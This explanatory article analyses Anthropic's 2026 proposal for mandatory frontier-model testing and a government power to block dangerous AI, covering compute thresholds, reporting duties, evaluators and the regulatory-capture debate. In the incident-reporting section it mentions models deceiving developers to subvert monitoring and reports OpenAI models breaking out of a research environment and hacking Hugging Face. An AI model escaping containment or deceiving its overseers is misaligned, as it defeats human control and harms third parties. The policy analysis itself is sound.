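# Anthropic's 2026 proposal for a US authority that could block dangerous AI models

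## What Amodei asked for in June 2026, and why then

On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on how governments should respond to fast-improving AI. He asked for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by a qualified third party, and for a government power to block or reverse the release of any model that poses an unacceptable danger. Both would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, and only to four risks: offensive cyber operations, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The essay also covers jobs and taxes, scientific innovation, the balance of power between state and society, and geopolitics.

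On the same day, Anthropic (2026) published the Advanced AI Framework, a policy document that sets out the request in more detail. Amodei's essay announces "a legislative proposal on frontier model testing", but the framework is a set of recommended provisions rather than a bill. For the blocking power, it lists possible approaches for legislators to choose from. Neither document names an agency to hold the power. Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, but he does not propose that the FAA or any other existing body do the job, and the framework uses only the placeholder "Agency".

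A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anthropic's proposed threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, has a threshold ten times higher, which Anthropic (2025) called an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models. Compute is only a proxy for danger, and the framework allows a switch to capability thresholds if dangerous models come to need less compute.

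Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or only inside the company. An independent evaluator is an outside body that examines a developer's models and safeguards and makes its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic already submits its systems for some testing before deployment to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Anthropic opposes it unless Congress passes a regime at least as strong as the framework, and even then wants it limited to the functions that the federal law covers.

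### The five elements

Amodei's regulatory proposal takes up five bullet points in an essay of several thousand words. It begins with testing, which would assess how much risk every model above a compute threshold poses in the four areas. The essay gives no figure for the threshold. Three of the areas are dangers in themselves, and the fourth, automated research and development, is included because AI systems that do AI research could bring on the other three faster.

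Amodei proposed that the government be able to "block or deter" a model's deployment if it determined, in light of the third-party assessment, that the model presents unacceptable risks. He said the power must extend only to the four risks, and the law must protect against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. "Deter" could mean a fine, which wouldn't block deployment. His wording also leaves unclear whether every model would need approval before release or whether the government would only have the weaker power to stop a model. The comparison with aircraft suggests approval, but the bullet point requires only that the government be able to intervene. The framework's options mostly follow the weaker reading.

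Amodei says that either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects could do the testing. He calls the second arrangement "regulatory markets". Anthropic had already suggested a system of private regulators in 2024.

Developers would also have to meet strong security standards for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An order blocking a model's release achieves little if someone can steal the weights and release them. Amodei wants companies to regularly attack their own defenses through red teaming and penetration testing, and to work with the government against major threat actors.

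The last element is prompt reporting of safety incidents in the four areas. The framework's deadline is 15 days, the same period Anthropic asked California to adopt in 2024 in place of 72 hours.

### Anthropic's position from 2023 to 2025

Amodei had already proposed much of this in July 2023, when he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, in the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), that each new model should have to pass demanding safety tests, both during development and before release. He compared AI models to cars and airplanes then too. In some respects he asked for more than he would in 2026. He suggested that legislation mandate the tests for all models and require a pass before deployment, and he accepted that such standards might slow AI development substantially. He also suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency,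 as an overseer. He conceded that the weak point was the science, because testing of AI systems was in its infancy and it was hard to learn everything a model might do wrong without deploying it broadly.

A year later, Anthropic declined to support an AI safety bill before California's legislature as drafted. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safety protocols meeting certain standards. It would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state sue for large penalties before any harm had occurred. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) objected most to this "pre-harm enforcement". It argued that best practices did not yet exist and that officials with no experience of building frontier models might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. It cited its own Responsible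 Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules by which it tests and safeguards its models. Senior staff had spent months drafting these rules, and the first product launch still exposed many ambiguities.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would publish whatever protocol they thought best, the state would punish lies about it, and a developer whose deficient protocol had contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability. The letter made an exception for "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety", where the state could act in advance. The June 2026 proposal goes well beyond that exception, because a model could be dangerous enough to block even if no catastrophe were imminent.

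Legislators then removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the enforcement provisions. On 21 August Anthropic (2024), this time in a letter signed by Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. One remaining worry was that the attorney general could seek injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) before any harm occurred. Under the 2026 framework, one option for an agency is to ask a court to block deployment. In the August letter, Anthropic also forecast that prescriptive rules of the kind that work in aerospace and car manufacturing could make more sense in perhaps two to three years. The essay came a little under twenty-two months later.

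SB 1047 did not become law. That October, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. It also said that relying on disclosure was flawed because a company could openly declare very weak safety practices. Anthropic nonetheless spent the following year promoting disclosure. Its 2025 paper *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed that the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and test results. The paper argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months, while disclosure could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation was warranted.

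State legislatures took up the idea. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 and by December was preparing for it to take effect on 1 January. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month with support from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 on 27 May 2026, two weeks before the essay (Perlo 2026, *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*). Amodei counts all three as transparency legislation. The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July, goes somewhat further because it requires companies to undergo annual outside audits, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains.

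In the essay, Amodei defends the caution of those years on two grounds. The first, which he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated tradeoffs. The second, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help produce biological weapons or misbehave autonomously, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Rules written then could have missed the main risks while burdening companies with pointless work. Amodei says this has happened repeatedly with Anthropic's own voluntary policies, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can consume 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are left out. Such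 mistakes are much harder to correct in legislation than in a company's own policy.

He also writes that the transparency measures were "not enough" but felt like all that was possible. Together with the October 2024 post, this suggests that Anthropic never thought disclosure was sufficient. The main change by June 2026 was in its view of what laws legislators could usefully write and might be willing to pass.

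### Why June 2026

Amodei's main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. The eighteen months that the company had given governments ran out the same month. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology companies and other organizations so that they could repair their software first.

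The *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Most of the figures here come from Anthropic and concern its own product, but outsiders had checked a fair number of the findings. In a separate scan of open-source software, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its finds as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4%, or over a thousand, as serious as the model had estimated. The UK's AI Security Institute separately found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

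Fixing flaws took much longer than finding them. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had patches by 22 May. An attacker with a similar model could exploit the rest until they were patched, and Anthropic expected many companies to have such models soon. It also said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. This is the best argument in the sources for a legal power to block models, because Anthropic held Mythos Preview back voluntarily and a competitor might release a similar model.

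Amodei's argument is much stronger on cyber risk than on other risks. His statements that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind are forecasts. On automated research, he refers to *When AI Builds Itself*, a report with some of Anthropic's internal data. The company had issued it on 4 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Mythos Preview also does not resolve Anthropic's 2025 objection about tests that go stale within months. Anthropic concedes in the framework that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline and does not yet have a mature body of independent evaluators, so by its own account the means of measuring the danger had improved less than the evidence for it.

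The US government had also begun to respond. In the week of the April announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). A month later, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The executive order that followed was much milder. It created a 30-day window in which companies may voluntarily submit frontier models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026). Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step and asked for binding rules.

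Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Amodei's ideas as going "far beyond anything currently under serious consideration in Washington". It also predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Such critics could point to the timing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June and, in the week of the essay, released Claude Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class. Less than three weeks earlier, the company had written that nobody's safeguards were yet good enough for such a release. The safeguards may well have improved in between, but Anthropic had to judge whether they had, and it had a commercial interest in the answer. Outside evaluation exists to check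 such judgments, whatever Anthropic's motives for proposing it.

Amodei writes that more aggressive regulation than the five elements might become necessary, though he does not specify it. A time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems threaten humanity as a whole and resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than airplanes. His example is biology, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far more severe than a cyberattack. For now, he argues that governments should write rules for the dangers already emerging and prepare to tighten them faster next time, the same reasoning he used to defend the caution of 2024.

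## Which companies the framework covers and what they must do

The duties in Anthropic's framework apply to "Covered Developers", which are companies that meet two conditions. First, the company develops AI models that need more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Second, it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI (adjusted for inflation) or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that meets only one condition has no duties under the framework, however capable its models are. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, with input from industry, academia and civil society.

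### The two-part test

Researchers usually estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The 6 comes from adding the roughly two operations per parameter needed to run one token through the model (a multiplication and an addition) to the roughly four needed to work out how to adjust the parameters.

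OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *scaling laws as governance clocks*. Its training therefore took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold.

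Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token (a design called mixture of experts), and the formula counts only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 30 billion are used at a time, would need about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens and would fall below the threshold.

The formula also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model is trained on tasks and rewarded for success, takes additional compute. The framework refers to "training FLOP" without specifying whether this later stage counts, or whether a company that adapts someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original. It also doesn't define "covered model", although most of the duties refer to one. Presumably the term means any model above the compute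 threshold from a company that meets the financial test, but a statute would have to define it and settle the other two questions.

Large laboratories easily exceed the financial threshold. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August, 130 times the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies that would meet both conditions.

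A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties, because it meets the compute test but not the money test. If investor funding then raises its research spending above $1 billion a year, it becomes a covered developer, even if it has no customers.

The framework is harder to apply to foreign developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kahn also notes that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, wants to quintuple its annual cloud and AI revenue to $100 billion. That implies about $20 billion now. If only 2.5% of that counts as AI revenue, Alibaba meets the financial threshold, and any model above 10^25 FLOP would make it a covered developer. But the developer obligations don't mention foreign companies or open weights. It's unclear how a US agency would get risk reports from a company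 that trains its models in China and posts the weights online, or how it would verify a private foreign firm's research budget. Amodei said in August that he favors rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks, but the June text contains no such rules.

### How well compute tracks danger

A company can estimate compute before training begins, whereas a capability threshold requires someone to test the model first to find out whether the law covers it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute as a first filter to identify potentially risky models for further scrutiny, and said that regulators should update the threshold and add other metrics over time. Anthropic's framework uses compute in roughly this way, since crossing the threshold triggers testing and reporting duties rather than a ban.

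Deciding where to set the threshold is harder. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* adds that he considers training compute an insufficient indicator of what a model can do. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Kaplan's post as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, a figure that includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the wording does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

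These figures support Anthropic's choice of 10^25 over California's 10^26. Under California's threshold, most of the Claude models of 2026 wouldn't count as frontier models. The figures also suggest that 10^25 will soon be too high, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model trained today with 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year and 2.8 × 10^23 in two years, slightly less than GPT-3 used.

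That extrapolation is probably too steep. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little at small scale and much more at large scale. In his made-up example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A small developer might therefore get only part of the gains that large laboratories measure on their biggest runs. But even if efficiency at smaller scales improved only threefold a year, a developer could match today's 10^25 models with a tenth of the compute in a little over two years.

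Reinforcement learning makes pretraining an even weaker guide to capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, as Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's data. A count of all training compute would include some of the extra work behind the later scores, which an estimate from parameters and pretraining tokens would leave out.

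More models will cross any fixed compute threshold as companies spend more on compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would exempt more of the efficient models that are the problem.

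Anthropic uses the financial test to exempt smaller developers without raising the compute threshold. But revenue is a worse proxy for danger than compute. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is no safer because its developer earns $100 million rather than $600 million. Anthropic acknowledges the problem with compute when it says that a capability threshold may eventually make sense, but it doesn't say what that threshold would measure or what would trigger the switch.

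### The duties and their deadlines

Some of the duties have firm deadlines and others have none.

| Duty | Deadline or frequency | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No date for the first version; annual certification of compliance | The public; the certification goes to the agency |
| Risk report | At least every six months | The public, with redactions |
| System card | At general release of a model that is materially more capable, or has materially weaker safeguards, than earlier ones | The public, with redactions |
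| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | The agency, other relevant federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Independent evaluation | Within six months of enactment, then "regularly" | The public, through the evaluator's review |
| Security program | Ongoing | A general description for the public; details for the agency on request |
| Penetration testing | "Regular" | The agency |
| Whistleblower channel | Ongoing | People inside the company; staff may also go to the authorities |

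In its safety framework, a company explains how it evaluates each of the four risks and how it decides whether to develop and deploy a model. It also names the corporate officer responsible and describes how it can change the document. The company has to follow what it publishes, but it largely chooses the content. Anthropic criticized disclosure rules for this weakness in 2024. The annual certification doesn't fix the problem, because a company can truthfully certify that it followed a weak policy.

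The risk report is more demanding. It must describe the relevant capabilities of all the models a company serves to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It must also explain how those capabilities could lead to a catastrophe, what the company has done to prevent it, and how much risk remains. Anthropic adds the unusual standard that someone who reads only the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the overall risk to someone with all of the company's information. This will be hard to meet for biological weapons, where the most informative test results may also be the most dangerous to publish. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but they must note what kind of material they removed.

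Six months is a long time at the current pace, given that only about two months separated Mythos Preview from a public model of the same class. System cards are supposed to fill the gap between risk reports, but a company needs one only when it deploys a model "for general access". Mythos Preview had no general release, so it would not have needed a system card and would only have had to appear in the next risk report, possibly months after the first partners received it.

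For incidents, the 15 days run from the moment a company discovers the incident or learns facts that would give it a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- theft of a model's weights, or malicious tampering with them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized (the framework borrows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk)
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
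- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The list could miss serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. California considered the attack to fall short of SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Anthropic's definition might not cover it either, because loss of control counts only if someone dies or gets hurt, and deception counts only if the model directs it at its own developer.

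The security program must protect model weights, the infrastructure for training and running models, partners' access and internal development processes from both insiders and outside attackers. Developers would tell the agency what categories of weakness their penetration tests had found and their progress in fixing them. They would also get channels for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs without permission. Anthropic asks only that the protection be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". It sets no minimum security standard and doesn't specify who would judge whether a developer's protection is sufficient.

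Employees and contractors would get an anonymous internal channel for raising compliance or safety concerns. Companies could not retaliate against people who report in good faith to the agency or other authorities, or use contracts to prevent such reports. These reports could matter a good deal, because much of the other evidence comes from the company itself. The agency could seek civil penalties from companies that skip evaluations, publish no safety framework or fail to report incidents.

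### What evaluators can see and publish

The main outside check is the independent evaluator. It would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the developer's most capable models, and "reasonable responses" to relevant questions about the models, their safeguards and the likelihood of a catastrophe. The provision doesn't give it free access to the company's records, so an evaluator that suspected a problem in the logs of an internal training run could ask about them but would not be entitled to see them.

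The evaluator would then publish a review of the latest risk report. The review would cover whether the report gives enough information, whether its reasoning is careful, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagrees with any key claim, especially about the level of risk. Evaluators could not disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they would otherwise generally be free to publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. Without that freedom, a company could use a confidentiality agreement to suppress an unfavorable assessment.

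However, the published review is tied to the risk report rather than to any particular release. The provision doesn't require an evaluator to finish before a developer releases a new model. A developer could release a much more capable model the day after a review appeared, with a system card it had written itself, and the next outside review might come half a year later.

By default, developers choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic recognizes that they may go "evaluator shopping" for the least demanding one. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would have to certify their independence, which could involve disclosing their funding and shareholdings. Other possible safeguards include a waiting period before evaluators'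 staff take jobs at AI companies and a common industry fund to pay for evaluations, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is reviewing.

Random assignment is the strongest of these measures because it removes the reward for leniency. But it is optional in the framework and requires a reasonable number of good evaluators. There are few signs of a large supply in 2026, as Anthropic concedes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, likewise concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The state has passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, but the full registry doesn't have to operate until 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. If Congress enacted the framework at the start of 2027, developers would need qualified evaluators by the middle of that year, about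 eighteen months before California's deadline.

Experienced people are a likely bottleneck. Vulnerability research is a far more established profession than assessing loss of control, yet by late May reviewers had checked less than a third of the serious flaws Mythos Preview had reported in open-source software. Experienced people also move between companies and their critics. After working on the Carnegie report, one co-author joined Anthropic and one adviser joined OpenAI. A strict waiting period between such jobs would protect independence but might make recruiting harder.

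Evaluators with access to models that lack their usual safeguards would need strong security, which small nonprofits may struggle to afford. Anthropic proposes government or pooled funding to help new organizations get started. It says that ideally a government agency would be able to do all the evaluation itself, and could eventually replace private evaluators. In the meantime, the company plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

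### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, is the best-known critic to accuse Anthropic of it. He says the company uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. In August he called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licenses, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* also describes a "regulatory capture scheme" and warns of a market in which only favored companies get the most advanced models.

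The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei remarked that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not addressed the alleged remark himself. The remark is secondhand and is weak evidence about the proposal either way.

Amodei replied that whether regulation entrenches large companies depends on what it contains. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs or capability. Consistent with this, Anthropic listed the exemption for smaller companies among SB 53's merits when it prepared for the law in December 2025.

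The text of the June framework supports Amodei's side of this argument. It doesn't require a small developer to write reports or hire an evaluator, even if its model is above the compute threshold. Sacks's later criticisms focus on that threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote in October that the draft bill then circulating in Congress would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies. On 30 November he argued that the threshold would impose costs on smaller developers that richer laboratories could absorb more easily. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models.

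Kaplan's figures, published four days later, undercut that comparison. If most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, some models at or near the frontier are less than ten times above the threshold. Raising it to 10^27 would exempt most of Anthropic's own models from scrutiny, which critics worried about favors to Anthropic probably don't want. The figures come from the company and help its case, and other laboratories may well use more compute. Sacks also has a point when he says "eventually", because as training gets cheaper and AI revenue grows, ordinary software companies could meet both conditions unless the annual review raises them.

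A stronger version of the capture charge concerns companies between the exempt start-ups and the largest developers. A developer with $600 million in AI revenue would have the same reporting and evaluation duties as Anthropic with $65 billion. Penalties would scale with revenue, but the cost of compliance mostly wouldn't. A challenger that spends $1 billion a year on research would face these costs before it had earned anything. Such a company is much more likely to threaten Anthropic than an exempt start-up is, and Amodei's reply about small competitors doesn't address it. The strength of the objection depends on the cost of compliance, which neither he nor Sacks estimated in these exchanges. At $20 million a year, a number chosen only for illustration, compliance would cost the equivalent of 2% of the challenger's research budget, which would be a nuisance but hardly a barrier to entry.

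Kahn defends AI regulation by comparing it to food safety rules. Large restaurant chains probably find these rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but the AI industry is already far more concentrated, with perhaps five companies that would meet the thresholds. Kahn also responds to Sacks's claim that China would not adopt the same constraints by noting that China has stricter laws on labeling AI-generated content. Those laws have little to do with testing for catastrophic risks, so they don't answer Sacks's point about unequal burdens.

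Sacks holds developers themselves responsible for safety and has described the fears about AI as "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, but he doesn't explain what would stop a dangerous model before it did harm. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a large company reason to be careful, but it does much less to deter a small one, which could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe. The exemption for small developers has a similar gap, because it protects competition by leaving out companies whose models could become dangerous as training gets more efficient.

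### Biological and cyber resilience

The second half of the framework aims to make attacks harder and recovery easier, which would help even against models that the developer rules don't cover. On biology, Anthropic recommends that companies selling synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. It also wants surveillance systems that can detect unfamiliar pathogens, stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, and faster development of vaccines and drugs. On cybersecurity, it proposes funding to maintain and repair open-source software, replacement of obsolete systems in critical infrastructure, and a reserve of hard-to-replace equipment for power and water operators. The national cybersecurity agency would be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports as it does now, each in under seven days. Anthropic gives no budget for these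 measures and says the most important investments would take years. For loss of control and automated research, it offers only directions for further work, such as finding ways to detect AI systems that act outside their developers' control and building infrastructure to shut them down.

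## How the framework's blocking power would work

Most duties in Anthropic's framework produce documents: system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews. A government agency would read them and, if it found one of four violations, could fine the developer, stop it from releasing more models, or restrict a model already in use. Anthropic says there is much room for debate about how to do this. It recommends penalties for lying and for skipping required steps under any design, but it offers the blocking power only as a set of "possible approaches" for legislators to combine. It suggests they could start with a mild version and revisit it as models and evaluators improve.

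### Violations, remedies and safeguards

The agency could act if:

- the developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four risk areas, even with safeguards running

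Only the last of the four violations concerns danger. The others are failures of process, and they would let the agency act against a developer whose models nobody has found dangerous. This makes sense as a way to get honest evidence, since a company that denies its evaluator access shouldn't benefit from the clean review that follows. But the list has gaps. A developer that fails to report an incident or publish a safety framework may have to pay a civil penalty, but the agency couldn't block anything on those grounds. A developer with badly protected weights would also commit none of the four violations unless the risk assessment or the evaluation took the chance of theft into account.

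The mildest remedy is a fine for deploying models without adequately mitigating their risks. The agency could also bar the developer from deploying more covered models until it corrects the violation. In "extreme cases" it could make the developer restrict use of, or access to, models already deployed. Anthropic doesn't define "extreme" or "significant", or say whether a restriction could mean complete withdrawal, although Amodei's talk of reversing releases suggests that it could. The question hardly matters for open-weight models, because copies people have already downloaded can't be recalled.

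Civil penalties would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global annual revenue, but Anthropic proposes no percentages. If a first penalty were, for example, 1% of revenue, a company with $65 billion in revenue would pay $650 million and one with $600 million would pay $6 million. Global revenue includes income from outside AI, so the penalty for Google's parent would be based partly on its advertising income. A covered developer with no sales would pay nothing, so a statute would need a minimum penalty or another measure, such as research spending. The newsletter writer thezvi writes in *AI #173* that if the government relies on fines alone, the fines need to be big.

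Anthropic offers legislators three safeguards against overreach. They could make the agency go to court for every remedy. They could let it act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of how dangerous a model is. They could also require it to hold equally capable models to the same standards and give developers a fast way to challenge its decisions in court. Because all of this is optional, one law that follows the framework might only let the agency sue for fines, while another might let it pull a model from the market by its own order.

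The equal-treatment rule would protect developers more than the Constitution does. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village had demanded a 33-foot easement from a homeowner for a water connection but only 15 feet from her neighbors, and the Supreme Court let her claim proceed. Plaintiffs have to show that the government treated them differently on purpose and without any rational basis. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) think it highly unlikely that an AI developer would win such a claim. Under Anthropic's rule, a rational basis wouldn't be enough to justify different treatment, which would have to be based on a model's evaluation record or its capabilities in the four risk areas. The agency would need comparable measurements to apply the rule, and it may not get them if evaluators use different tests.

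### A biological risk in a model already on sale

Suppose an evaluator publishes a review on 1 March. It concludes that a model on sale since January gives people without scientific training serious help in making a dangerous pathogen, even with the developer's filters running, and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Even if the developer disagrees, the evaluator's finding is enough to establish a violation, because Anthropic's proposal requires such a finding from only one of them.

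In a light version of the law, the agency has to sue the developer, and a judge hears experts from both sides before deciding whether to order restrictions on the model. If this takes 90 days, the model stays on sale until the end of May. Anthropic suggests that when a catastrophic risk is imminent, the courts could fast-track the lawsuit, or the agency could impose a provisional remedy that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. But someone who gets help from the model in March may need many months to produce a weapon, so the agency might have good evidence of a grave risk and still be unable to show that an attack is imminent.

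Officials could also interpret "imminent" loosely. The newsletter thezvi questions what the word would mean in practice, since the government had just forced Claude Fable 5 offline on 90 minutes' notice when, in the newsletter's view, there was no imminent risk.

In a strong version, the agency orders the restriction itself on 2 March, and the developer complies while it asks a court for expedited review. This protects the public almost three months sooner if the evaluator is right, but if not, the developer loses sales until the court reverses the order. A company with Anthropic's August revenue takes in about $178 million a day. If the restricted model brought in half of that and customers didn't switch to the company's other models, a 30-day review would cost the company about $2.7 billion in lost sales. Anthropic doesn't say how much evidence a court should demand in either version, or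 how far the court should defer to the agency.

In this example, a ban on further models would be the wrong remedy because it would leave the dangerous model on sale and might keep a safer successor off the market. To restrict the existing model, the agency would have to persuade a court, or decide for itself, that the case was extreme enough. The developer could end the dispute by improving its filters, since the violation depends on the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Anthropic doesn't specify who would check that the new filters work. The evaluator is the obvious choice, but a second full review could take longer than the lawsuit.

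### A danger that the evaluator missed

Suppose neither the evaluator nor the developer's risk report identifies anything alarming, but government testers then discover that the model can help with a weapon-making step the evaluator never examined. This could easily happen. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) counts classified intelligence and expertise on biological weapons among the government's real assets for testing models, although agencies don't yet have usable arrangements for sharing them.

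If Congress has adopted confined discretion, the agency can't act on this discovery. It isn't allowed to pursue a remedy based on its own assessment of risk, and neither the developer nor the evaluator has found a significant risk. So it can't fine the developer, hold back its next model or restrict the current one, however good the testers' evidence is.

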